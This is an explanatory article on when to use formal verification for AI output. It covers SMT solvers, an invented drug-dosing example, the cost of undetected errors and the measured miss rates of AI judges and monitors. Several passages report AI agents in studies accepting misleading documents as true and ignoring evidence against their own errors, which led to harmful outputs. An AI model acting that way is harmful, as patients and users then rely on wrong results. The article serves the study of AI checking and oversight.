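# When to upgrade an AI output checker to formal methods: the cost of silent errors and whether the property can be encoded

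## What does a formal check do that other checks of AI output do not?

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a program, a set of rules or a single statement has a precisely stated property. Engineers first used them on chips, operating systems and control software, where a mistake could be very expensive. Developers now also apply them to the output of AI systems, including answers to customers, code, access permissions and plans that an AI agent is about to carry out. A language model's wrong answers tend to look as plausible as its right ones. The applied mathematician Cook points out in *Automation and Validation* that an AI that is right 90% of the time can be very valuable, provided someone has a way to find the 10% it gets wrong.

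In a verification pipeline, an AI system produces an output, a checker examines it and returns a verdict, and a person or another program uses the verdict to accept the output, reject it or send it to someone for review. A silent error is a wrong output that gets past every check and that someone then acts on without knowing it is wrong. Silent errors are the main reason to use a stronger checker, since handling an error that the pipeline already catches usually takes no more than a retry or some of a reviewer's time.

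### From output to action

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sells a formal check for chatbots that answer questions about an organisation's own rules. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes the setup. A company uploads a document, such as its leave policy, and the product extracts logical rules and variables from it, which staff then review and test. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* describes how the product checks an answer. A language model translates the user's question and the chatbot's answer into premises (the employee works full time and has been there 24 months) and claims (the employee is eligible for parental leave). The product then compares the claims with the rules and returns one or more of seven findings.

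| Verdict | Meaning | Action that AWS recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The premises and rules prove the claims | Serve the answer and log the finding |
| Invalid | The claims contradict the rules | Have the model rewrite the answer, then check again |
| Satisfiable | The claims hold in some cases and fail in others | Add the missing conditions, or ask the user |
| Impossible | The premises or the rules contradict each other | Ask the user; if it recurs, inspect the rules |
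| Translation ambiguous | The text has several possible readings | Ask the user |
| Too complex | The input exceeds the processing limits | Split the input, or send a fallback message |
| No translations | Nothing in the text matches the policy's variables | Serve the answer without this check, or use other filters |

A "valid" verdict means that the claims provably follow from the premises and rules, and "invalid" means that they provably contradict the rules. A simple filter has no equivalent of the "satisfiable" verdict. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* describes a leave policy that requires a year of service and a form, HR-101. A chatbot tells someone with two years of service that they qualify but does not mention the form. Nothing in the answer is false, but an employee who relied on it could lose the leave. The check returns "satisfiable" with a scenario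 in which the claim fails, which a developer can pass back to the model.

The customer's application decides what to do with each verdict, because the product blocks nothing by itself. That design choice deserves about as much thought as the check. For instance, a team that considers unchecked answers dangerous would want to override the recommendation in the last row.

### The usual checkers

The simplest checkers test an output's form. A schema check confirms that the output has the right fields and data types. A rule check compares it with simple hand-written conditions, such as that the money going into a transaction equals the money coming out. When an output fails either check, the checker names the field or rule at fault. Cook calls such consistency checks necessary but not sufficient, which seems right because a correctly formatted dose can still be fatal.

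When the AI output is a program, a developer can test it by running it on selected inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Passing these tests shows only that the program is correct for those inputs.

An AI judge is a language model that a team uses to decide whether another model's output is correct or acceptable. It returns an opinion, usually with a score or a short explanation. It can assess a wide range of qualities, including ones that nobody has a formula for, such as whether a letter to a patient is kind or whether a summary leaves out the main point. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes such judges as easy to deploy but probabilistic, so only measurement can show how far to trust an acceptance. A human reviewer also gives a judgement, and may notice a problem that nobody had thought to check for.

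A runtime monitor watches an AI agent, a system that acts by calling tools such as booking or payment software. Before each call, the monitor compares the proposed step with a set of rules and blocks it if it breaks one. The evidence it produces is a record of the steps so far and any it blocked. Because a monitor checks one step at a time, it has trouble with rules about what the agent must do later. For example, one rule that He and colleagues use requires an agent to read a file back after writing it, but a check at the time of writing cannot establish that the agent will read it.

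### The formal checkers

Every formal checker needs a specification, which is a statement in a formal language of what must be true of an output or a program. Someone has to write the specification, and the checker then determines whether it holds in all the cases it covers. Formal checkers differ mostly in the kinds of statements they can check.

A type system is the part of a programming language that sorts data into kinds and rejects programs that mix them wrongly. If a programmer gives pounds and kilograms different types, the compiler rejects any code that adds one to the other and reports the line with the mismatch. A program that passes cannot make that mistake in any run. Smaragdakis, a computer scientist at the University of Athens, describes the same guarantee in his lecture slides: if a sound analysis finds a program well-typed, the program has no type errors when it runs.

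An SMT solver is a program that checks whether any values satisfy a set of logical formulas about numbers, bit strings and similar data. *Basic Commands*, part of Microsoft's guide to the widely used solver Z3, lists three possible answers. "Sat" means such values exist, and the user can then request an example. "Unsat" means none exist. "Unknown" means the solver could not decide, and a careful pipeline does not count it as a pass.

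A model checker searches the sequences of events that a system can go through for one that breaks the specification, and returns that sequence if it finds one. The compliance-testing project *MANTRA* (2026) produces the same kind of evidence with an SMT solver, Z3. Where a set of compliance checks for AI agents conflicts with a model of the agents' world, Z3 returns a concrete series of events on which the two give different results. Searches like this often have a length limit, and the guarantee then doesn't cover longer sequences, which might still contain a violation. The theorem in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) states, in effect, that if the solver finds no violation up to a chosen length, then no session of that length or shorter contains one.

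A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, checks every step of a mathematical proof. A person or an AI has to find the proof, which is the hard part, but the specification can be almost anything that mathematics can express. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, describes in *Lean* how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a data compression library, from C to Lean. The converted code passed the test suite, which covered only the inputs somebody had chosen, and the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input.

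### An invented drug

Suppose a language model has drafted the dosing rule for an invented drug. Patients under 50 kg get 15 mg/kg of body weight, and those at 50 kg or more get a flat 1,000 mg. The clinical team wants one property to hold: no dose exceeds 15 mg/kg.

Someone tests the rule at 20, 40, 70 and 90 kg, and all four tests pass. The doses are 300, 600, 1,000 and 1,000 mg, or 15, 15, 14.3 and 11.1 mg/kg.

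To put the same question to an SMT solver, one writes down the rule and then the opposite of what one wants. In Z3's input language, with w for the weight in kilograms, it looks like this:

```
(declare-const w Real)
(define-fun dose () Real
  (ite (< w 50.0) (* 15.0 w) 1000.0))
(assert (> w 0.0))
(assert (> dose (* 15.0 w)))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The "ite" (if-then-else) expression sets the dose to 15 times the weight if the weight is below 50, and to 1,000 otherwise. The last assertion describes a violation, a dose above 15 mg/kg, so the solver searches for a patient weight at which the rule gives an overdose. It returns "sat" and a weight, for instance 50 kg, at which the rule gives 1,000 mg (20 mg/kg) although the limit is 750 mg. An input or sequence of events that violates the specification, like this one, is called a counterexample.

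An experienced tester would have tried 50 kg anyway, because errors tend to occur at a rule's boundaries. A rule this small hardly needs a solver, but if it also covered kidney function, age and three interacting drugs, its boundaries would be much harder to list by hand.

A solver provides one solution if one exists, according to University of Washington course notes. Here it returned one weight, but every weight from 50 kg to just under 66.7 kg violates the limit, so a developer who patched only the 50 kg case would leave most of the fault in place.

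The repair is to give 15 mg/kg up to a maximum of 1,000 mg. In the script, only the line that defines the dose changes:

```
  (ite (< (* 15.0 w) 1000.0) (* 15.0 w) 1000.0))
```

Now the solver returns "unsat", meaning that no weight satisfies the description of a violation. This result covers every weight at once because, as Microsoft's *Propositional Logic* explains, a formula is true in all cases exactly when its negation is true in none. The solver derives a contradiction from the formulas without going through a list of weights, and a reader can do the same by hand. Every weight falls into one of two cases. If 15w is below 1,000, the dose equals 15w, which cannot exceed itself. If 15w is 1,000 or more, the dose is 1,000, which cannot exceed 15w.

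However, the proof covers "every weight" only within the chosen model. Course notes from Wellesley College illustrate this by using a solver to look for a number x for which x + 1 is smaller than x. The solver returns "unsat" (no such number exists) for the mathematical integers, but for 4-bit machine numbers it returns "sat" and gives 7, because adding 1 to 7 overflows and wraps round to a negative number. The script above treats weights and doses as exact real numbers, so its proof does not cover rounding by the hospital's pump. If the pump rounds to the nearest 10 mg, a 41.2 kg patient's 618 mg becomes 620 mg, slightly over the limit.

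A counterexample can also show that the property, rather than the rule, was wrong. A label for acetaminophen (paracetamol) injection published by the US drug regulator, the FDA, has the same step as the invented drug. Every six hours, adults and adolescents under 50 kg get 15 mg/kg, and those of 50 kg and over get 1,000 mg. A solver with the property "no dose exceeds 15 mg/kg" would return the 50 kg patient here too, and an engineer who changed the rule to satisfy the property would be departing from the approved dose. The solver can only show that the rule and the property disagree, so a clinician has to decide which one to change. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) divides the work in the same way, leaving the human to check the question while the verifier checks the answer.

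When the rule is at fault, the counterexample can help the AI that wrote the rule fix it. In *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025), a language model proposes an invariant, a statement that stays true each time a program goes round a loop. Z3 looks for a case that breaks the invariant, and the model gets that case back with an instruction to repair it. Across 133 benchmark problems, the process took between one and five rounds. *AutoCedar* (2026), which describes a system in which a language model writes access-control policies, warns that fixing the latest failure may bring back an earlier one, so each new draft must be checked against the whole specification again.

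### What a "yes" is worth

A checker is sound if it rejects everything that violates the stated specification, and complete if it accepts everything that satisfies it. The software engineer Bertrand Meyer, who defines the terms similarly in Communications of the ACM, notes that either property is easy to achieve alone. For example, a bank that refuses every card payment lets no fraud through, but it also blocks every legitimate payment. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, shows that no checker can have both properties in general for sufficiently interesting questions about programs. The drug rule uses arithmetic simple enough for a solver to achieve both.

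When designers must choose between missing errors and raising false alarms, Meyer would keep soundness, because a missed error usually does more damage. He qualifies this advice because, in his experience, false alarms make an analysis tool useless when people stop reading its warnings. People will probably switch off a sound checker that rejects half of all good outputs.

The word "sound" can mislead a buyer because tools differ in which verdict they guarantee. Slides from the University of Washington contrast a verifier, which answers "right" or "might be wrong", with a linter (a tool that looks for suspicious code), which answers "wrong" or "might be right". Smaragdakis calls an analysis sound if whatever it claims is true. A pipeline meant to stop silent errors needs the guarantee to apply when the checker accepts an output.

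Even a sound checker guarantees only that the outputs it accepts meet the specification. Its miss rate, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, can still be well above zero, because an output can be wrong in a way the specification doesn't cover. AWS gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the checker may find the claim valid.

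Some checkers return a certificate, which is evidence that other people can check much more easily than they could find it. A "sat" result comes with an example, such as 50 kg, that anybody can check by putting it into the dosing rule and doing the multiplication. An "unsat" result has no example, so a sceptic needs a proof, which Z3 has an option to produce. Anyone who checks the proof doesn't have to trust the solver. *LLM2SMT* (2026) tried this on a solver that an AI coding agent had written from scratch, using Lean to check the solver's proofs. The solver handled nearly as many benchmark problems as mature ones, in a single branch of logic. Generating the proofs was the hardest part and still failed on a number of problems. The arrangement is still sensible, because a bad proof is rejected and so doesn't give false assurance.

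The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but has no proof of its own. The operating-system kernel seL4 has machine-checked proofs that reach from its specification down to its binary code, and its developers publish the assumptions behind those proofs, which cover the assembly code, boot code, machine interface, hardware, and direct memory access by devices. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool verifies the compiled program on some processors, so users of those processors no longer need to trust the compiler or the linker.

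For the invented drug, the trusted base includes the solver, the match between the formula and the software in the pump, the scale that weighed the patient, and the sentence about 15 mg/kg, which is probably the weakest item. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the statement somebody intended. Cook considers proving the wrong thing far more likely than a fault in the prover. Prover faults do occur, but they are rare.

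### One output, the rules behind it, or the model

A formal check can apply to a single output, the program or rule set that produces outputs, or the AI model itself.

Checking a single output often does not require a solver. If an AI proposes 1,000 mg for a patient who weighs 52 kg, an ordinary rule check can calculate the dose as 19.2 mg/kg and catch the error. Every value is known, so a solver would have nothing to search. A solver becomes useful for a single output when a fact is unknown, such as whether the employee submitted form HR-101, or when the conclusion depends on many rules together.

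Formally checking a program or rule set establishes in advance whether all its future outputs will meet the specification. The check in the drug example worked this way. *AutoCedar* does the same by checking each AI-written access policy against requirements that people have reviewed, as does Zelkova, an analyser that applies SMT solving to cloud access policies. When the AI's output is a program, as with the compression library, a single proof covers every later run.

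Plans for AI agents fall in between, and experiments by He and colleagues show why it matters what is checked. In their system, an agent writes its plan as a small program, and the automated verifier Dafny checks the plan against the rules before the agent calls any tool. A runtime monitor then checks each call. On 207 tasks with four language models, no run broke a rule. The alternatives they tested, an AI judge and other monitors, each kept at most 93% of runs free of violations.

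Most of that came from the monitor. On the airline tasks, verifying the plans raised the share of runs without a violation from 74% to 80% with one model, and from 54% to 56% with another. Violations remained because some plans had not passed every check, and an agent can depart from even a flawless plan. Both figures reached 100% only when the monitor was present. The design nearly guarantees that score, since the monitor blocks any call that breaks the formulas used for scoring, and the researchers corrected and added formulas while auditing the results. An agent can also follow the rules without completing its task. The first model had no violations with the monitor but completed 60% of the airline tasks.

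Proofs about the model itself are much newer. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) note that researchers generally consider sound verification of large language models infeasible because of their size. Their method has a narrower goal, which is to bound the probability that the response to one given prompt has a certain property. It builds a tree of possible responses and always extends the most probable unfinished one. The combined probability of the finished responses that pass gives a lower bound, and adding the probability of everything still unresolved gives an upper bound. Both bounds are correct whenever the search stops. On five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the method certified as risky up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling method did.

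This is real progress, but the result holds for one prompt at a time, and if an AI judge decides whether a response passes, the judge's mistakes carry over into the bound. A hospital or bank that wants a formal guarantee today has to get it for individual outputs, or for the rules and code behind them.

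## What does an undetected error cost?

In the earlier example, a language model proposes 1,000 mg of the invented drug for a 52 kg patient. If a rule check stops the dose, the error is loud and does little harm. If every check accepts the dose and a nurse gives it, the error is silent, and the harm includes the overdose's effects on the patient and anything that follows until somebody works out what happened.

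A false rejection is the opposite mistake, where the checker blocks a correct dose. This usually causes a delay, which can harm a patient who needs the drug quickly. An abstention, such as a solver's "unknown", is not an error, because the checker gives no verdict and the case goes to a person.

An error is silent if people didn't know about it when they acted. Whether and when someone finds it later changes the cost but not the definition. Researchers define silent errors slightly differently. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 chatbot conversations and found that in 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Some of those users presumably noticed the mistake and left, so the share of silent errors is probably lower. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers 22 incidents in one AI agent system in everyday use.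 It counts at least 28 occasions on which an error signal existed in the system but never reached a person in a form they could act on, which for costing purposes is the same as having no signal.

### The yearly loss

The expected yearly loss from silent errors is

**N × p × m × L**

where N is the number of outputs a year, p the share of them that are wrong, m the miss rate and L the average loss from one silent error. A pipeline with 1,000,000 outputs a year, 1% of them wrong, produces 10,000 wrong outputs. A checker with a 5% miss rate accepts 500 of these. At $2,000 each, the silent errors cost $1 million a year.

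William Levinson had already proposed this idea in a reader comment on a column by the statistician Wheeler (2011), *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*. He suggested multiplying the dollar cost of a failure by the probability that it occurs and the probability that nobody detects it. He conceded that exact figures are much harder to get in practice than in theory, and recommended including optimistic and pessimistic estimates. That is good advice, because modest uncertainties in the inputs multiply into a large one. If p could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, m from 2% to 10% and L from $1,000 to $4,000, the yearly loss could be anywhere from $100,000 to $8 million.

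N can be read from a log. The miss rate is harder to get, because a team has to measure it on outputs already known to be wrong, and for all the checks combined. Two checkers that each miss 5% of errors together miss only 0.25% if their misses are independent, but often they are not. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza et al., 2025) describes the loss of Sleipner A, a Norwegian offshore platform whose concrete base collapsed during a test in 1991. A computer simulation had underestimated the shear forces in a wall by 45%. An independent team had checked the results with different software, but its model was also too coarse to show the weak spot. The loss came to about $700 million.

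L is the average cost of a silent error, which can be far from the average cost of all errors. Suppose 9,500 of the 10,000 wrong outputs would cost $100 each and the other 500 would cost $2,000 each, for an average of $195. If the checker catches all the cheap errors and misses all the expensive ones, a team that used $195 for L would expect to lose $97,500 a year but would actually lose $1 million. This is realistic because cheap errors, such as a missing field, are often the easiest to catch.

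A better AI model lowers p but not necessarily m. Potts and Sudhof replaced the 2024 chatbot answers in their data with answers from three newer models. Failures became much rarer, but the vast majority of the remaining ones were still invisible.

### What the average leaves out

Two very different businesses can have the same expected loss of $1 million a year. One has about 500 independent errors a year at $2,000 each. The other has a 1% chance each year of a single $100 million loss.

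| | 500 errors of $2,000 | 1% chance of $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $1 million | $1 million |
| Standard deviation | About $45,000 | About $10 million |
| Typical year | $0.9 to $1.1 million | No loss |
| Chance of losing over $2 million in a year | Practically none | 1% |
| Chance of ten years without any loss | Practically none | 90% |

The business with 500 small errors can budget for them. The other business will most likely go ten years without an error, and its managers may conclude that their checks work. If it has $50 million in reserves, one bad year will bankrupt it. Expected loss alone is a poor guide to such a risk, so a team also needs to ask how large a loss it could survive.

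The same $2,000 errors can produce either pattern. Suppose a single rule governs 5% of the million outputs, and there is a 1% chance that the rule is wrong all year without anyone noticing. If it is, the 50,000 wrong outputs cost $100 million. AI pipelines are prone to this because one model, prompt or rule table handles every case, whereas different clerks tend to make different mistakes. In Ireland, a recruitment test for public-service jobs gave 12,656 applicants wrong results because nobody had updated two of the six situational questions, according to Polish Express' *12 656 osób nie dostało pracy w urzędach przez zaniżony wynik rekrutacji*. The news site calls the scorer AI, but any scoring program could have had this fault.

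Time to discovery also matters much more when an error repeats. Finding one result of a faulty rule lets a team stop the rest, whereas finding an independent slip does nothing to prevent the next one. The $100 million loss therefore shrinks to about $8 million if someone notices the faulty rule after a month, and to about $274,000 after a day.

In some systems, each day an error goes undetected also does more harm than the day before. Bernardi and colleagues describe how the clock in the Patriot missile-defence system drifted further the longer the system ran. After 8 hours, the error equalled 20% of the window in which the radar looked for its target. By 25 February 1991, one battery had been running for over 100 hours and its clock was off by about a third of a second. The battery failed to engage an incoming Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers.

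Some harm, such as a stroke during surgery, cannot be reversed however quickly people find the error. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) examines a navigation device for sinus surgery whose manufacturer added machine learning in 2021. In roughly the three years before that, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured. Most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where the surgeon's instruments were inside the patient's head. These reports are not enough to establish the cause, and the device's current owner says no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. If the allegations are right, though, no one noticed the errors until the instrument had injured the patient,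 and finding them faster after that would have helped only later patients.

A British screening failure combined repetition, delay and irreversible harm. Bernardi and colleagues report that about 50,000 women had missed invitations to a final breast-cancer screening since 2009, and that the problem became public only in 2018. Early estimates were that it may have shortened the lives of between 135 and 270 women. The root cause was that the IT system, which was ordinary software rather than AI, defined age differently from the national service specifications.

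### How older fields priced non-detection

Engineers were rating how hard failures are to detect long before language models existed. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) dates from 1949, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s. A team lists the ways a product or process can fail and rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A detection rating of 10 means that people have almost no chance of noticing the failure in time. Multiplying the three ratings gives a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000, and teams traditionally dealt with the failures with the highest numbers first.

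Unlike p, m and L, the ratings multiplied here are only ranks. A miss rate of 10% lets through twice as many errors as one of 5%, but a detection rating of 10 only means that detection is worse than at a rating of 5. *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) describes the odd results of multiplying ranks. The method can never produce 88% of the numbers between 1 and 1,000, while 24 combinations of ratings all give 120. One more point of severity adds 64 to the result if occurrence and detection are both 8, but only 1 if both are 1. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed" for much the same reasons.

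Duplicate scores can be dangerous. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, compares a life-threatening failure that inspectors almost always catch (severity 10, occurrence 6, detection 2) with one that customers barely notice and nobody checks for (severity 2, occurrence 6, detection 10). Both score 120. In AIAG (2019), the US car industry's standards group announced a replacement for this score, a lookup table called Action Priority that gives severity the most weight and detection the least. It ranks the life-threatening failure high and the trivial one low.

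That change is a useful warning for anyone worried about silent errors, since an error can go unnoticed for years because it hardly matters. Wheeler considers all risk priority numbers nonsense, but still thinks FMEA is better than doing nothing before production starts, when no data exist and the list may at least reveal something the team overlooked.

Safety engineers in the process industries work with actual probabilities. Their main standard, IEC 61508, covers electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Such a system sits idle until an emergency, which the standard calls a demand, so a fault can stay hidden for years. In the lecture notes *TPK4120*, Vatn (2022) explains that a dangerous failure leaves the system unable to do its job. Engineers call the failure "detected" if an automatic self-test finds it soon after it happens,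 and "undetected" if only a periodic proof test or a real emergency reveals it. The standard's counterpart to a false rejection is a spurious trip, in which the system shuts something down for no reason.

Suppose a system has a single channel (one valve, with no backup). Let λ be its yearly rate of dangerous undetected failures and T the number of years between proof tests. The chance that a hidden failure has occurred t years after a test is roughly λt. This rises from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so the average probability that the system fails when needed is λT/2.

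HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the British workplace-safety regulator, applies this to a valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year and a test every four years:

0.016 × 4 / 2 = 0.032

On average, the valve would fail in about one emergency out of 31. The figures are illustrative, and the approximation requires λT to be small and repairs to be quick. The fuller formula in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) adds the time a system is out of action after a detected failure. The approximation also assumes that each test finds every hidden failure, which Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call "overly optimistic" for many applications.

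HSE then adds a cheap partial test every three months, which finds the faults responsible for 0.009 of the 0.016 failures a year. The average falls from 0.032 to 0.015. Running the partial test every hour would lower it only to 0.014, because the other faults can still go undetected for up to four years, until the next full test. Similarly, if a team checks AI output more and more thoroughly for one type of error, the remaining loss soon comes almost entirely from the types that nobody checks.

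In an AI pipeline, the checker is the safety system, each wrong output is a demand, and m corresponds to the probability of failure on demand. The comparison is limited because the λT/2 formula is for systems that face a demand no more than about once a year, while the checker in the earlier example faces 10,000 wrong outputs a year, or more than one an hour. If it stopped working, the first silent error would probably follow within an hour or two. For systems used this often, IEC 61508 uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead.

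A second limit is that valves fail at random, whereas a flaw in a model or rule produces the same error whenever the same situation arises. Vatn notes that IEC 61508 quantifies only random hardware failures, so a team shouldn't present λT/2 as the miss rate of an AI judge. The reasoning about T, the time between audits, is still useful. If faults appear at random moments and only a full audit reveals them, they go unnoticed for T/2 on average, so auditing twice as often halves the damage from a repeated fault.

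### AI errors that went unnoticed

The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses an automated tool to decide some claims for survivors' benefits. The tool extracts data from documents such as death certificates, applies encoded rules and issues a decision (Nieberg, 2026, *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims*). In one case it approved $22,692 in two days for the family of a veteran who had died of hypertension, although the claim needed a medical opinion to link that to pulmonary hypertension, a different condition. In April 2026, the department's inspector general reported at least $2.7 million in wrong payments between September 2023 and August 2024, 20 months after that period ended. The decisions come from fixed rules rather than a learned model, but an AI system that applied the same mistaken rule would fail in the same way. Families who were paid too much also had little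 reason to complain, so the department lost one of the usual ways of discovering an error.

A hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, used AI software to detect missing drugs. HealthDay's *At A Tennessee Hospital, Nurse Stole Fentanyl And AI Missed It* (2026) reports that for months, sometimes daily, a nurse stole fentanyl left over from operations and the software raised no alarm. Staff found out because the nurse was slurring his words and struggling to stay awake. The state nursing board said the software should have flagged the discrepancies, although one outside expert wondered whether the hospital had used it incorrectly. Nobody has published what the missed thefts cost, and nobody knows how often such malfunctions happen because hospitals don't have to report them.

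Ontario's use of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the medical notes, shows how hard it is to tell whether silent errors are occurring. Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients* covers an audit of these scribes. In procurement tests, all 20 approved vendors' products produced at least one inaccuracy, such as invented or missing information. About 5,000 doctors in the province use scribes. The responsible minister replied that the errors had come up in testing, not in real appointments. That is weak reassurance, because an error in a real appointment is recorded as an error only if the doctor notices it.

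Broader figures are scarce. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, collected 36 public incidents and classed 19 as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and people found the problem through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The median time to detection was 72 hours across all incidents and 30 days for the five failures in the evaluation process itself. The sample leans towards severe cases that reached courts or regulators, and Bajaj assigned the labels. The overall median also seems inconsistent with the paper's statement that silent failures come to light after weeks or months. If that were true of all 19, which are more than half the sample, the median could not be three days. Any such collection will also understate the delay, since it leaves out errors nobody has found yet.

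### When someone else pays

The loss L covers everyone an error harms, but the operator of a pipeline may pay only part of it. If a silent error costs $2,000 and the operator pays $200 of that, the operator's share of the $1 million yearly loss is $100,000. A better checker that costs $300,000 a year and prevents most of the errors would reduce the total loss by more than its price, but the operator would lose money by buying it.

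Sometimes an error even looks like a gain. Medicare, the US public health insurance for people over 65, is running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve certain treatments, to cut wasteful procedures. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful back condition. Medicare refused him a steroid injection three times, and he learned only at the third refusal that AI had made the decision. Not every refusal is wrong, but when one is, the patient bears the pain while the programme records a saving, so a team that estimated L from the programme's budget could get a negative number.

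People who bear the loss may also be unable to prove that an error occurred. Faults in Horizon, an accounting system the British Post Office introduced in 1999, made it look as though money was missing from local branches. Bernardi and colleagues report more than 900 false accusations of fraud against the people who ran those branches, and link 13 suicides to the scandal. Bajaj points out that auditors treated the system's output as the truth. The victims knew from the start that something was wrong, but their complaints did not count as evidence against the software.

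Courts can make the operator compensate a person harmed by an error. When Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. To get compensation, though, the customer has to discover the error and be able to show what the system told him. A patient may never learn that AI-written notes omitted a symptom, and so would have no reason to make a claim.

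## How rare can tests, AI judges and human reviewers show undetected errors to be?

The miss rate is the hardest part of the loss formula to estimate, and the accuracy figure people usually quote for a checker is a poor guide to it. Suppose an AI system gets 10% of its outputs wrong and a judge reviews every output. If the judge has a 5% error rate on both correct and incorrect outputs, it accepts 5% of the incorrect ones, so 0.5% of all outputs become silent errors. If it instead misses 40% of the incorrect outputs, 4% of all outputs become silent errors.

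Both judges could truthfully claim to be 95% accurate. With 1,000 outputs, they might do the following:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 100 | 5 | 40 |
| Correct outputs rejected, of 900 | 45 | 10 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Miss rate | 5% | 40% |

Judge B rarely rejects good work, which offsets its missed errors in the overall score. A judge that accepted everything would be 90% accurate here without catching any errors.

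This is why a team has to measure the miss rate on outputs it knows to be wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of outputs, then measuring the judge's accuracy separately on the correct and incorrect ones. In its example, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This judge approves 60% of answers from a system that is right half the time, which overstates the system's accuracy, but only 87% from a system that is right 95% of the time, which understates it.

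Labels need to be much more accurate than the judge they are used to test, and often they aren't. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited a set of medical calculation problems and found that at least 27% of the reference answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute. Nobody can measure a 1% miss rate against labels with that many errors. When the work is less clear-cut, people also disagree about what counts as an error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written medical notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes.

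### What AI judges miss

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but missed over 75% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so their overall accuracy still looked good. The judge that caught the most invalid feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still missed 46.5% of it and rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback.

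These models are old, and newer ones don't always err on the lenient side. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs to check whether an AI agent had completed its task. The programs accepted between 4% and 21% of the wrong results, but they failed to accept between 30% and 79% of the valid ones. A team therefore can't assume that a miss rate measured on one task will hold for another, or that a checker with a low miss rate will accept most valid results.

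Omissions are especially hard for judges to catch. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) tested this by deleting a required step from worked solutions and asking language models whether the answer still followed. The largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, passed 95.3% of these solutions. It flagged 29.3% of the solutions with an invented fact inserted, so it wasn't approving everything. This is most likely because a judge can question a statement it sees, but has to reconstruct the whole argument to notice a missing one. The chatbot answer that left out form HR-101 had this kind of error, and the formal check caught it because the leave policy names the form.

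*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, on simulated radiology paperwork, such as drafts for a meeting about a cancer patient's treatment. In about half of the cases, one document contained a plausible but misleading statement, for example the wrong side of the body in a transfer letter. With only basic permissions, 19.4% of runs contained a serious error. Adding 11 fixed rules lowered this to 16.7%, a drop that could be due to chance, and also adding an AI judge lowered it to 13.2%.

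About two-thirds of the serious errors remained with both checks in place. For two of the agents, the researchers replaced the small judge with Sonnet 5.5 and saw no further improvement. The agents had usually opened the misleading document and accepted it as true, and the rules could mostly confirm where a statement came from but not whether it was true. About two-thirds of the actions the checks blocked were harmless. The cases were synthetic and in German, so these percentages are not error rates for real hospitals, but the test does show that a sensible pair of checks can miss most serious errors when the false information looks well supported.

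Errors sometimes go uncorrected even when the system already has evidence against them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of systems of several AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The researchers suggest giving that evidence to an independent judge, which seems worth trying if the judge really is independent.

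### Why more judges add little

Multiplying two checkers' miss rates to get a combined miss rate assumes that their misses are independent. Kohli (2026) tested that assumption in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

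The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that k correlated ones are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

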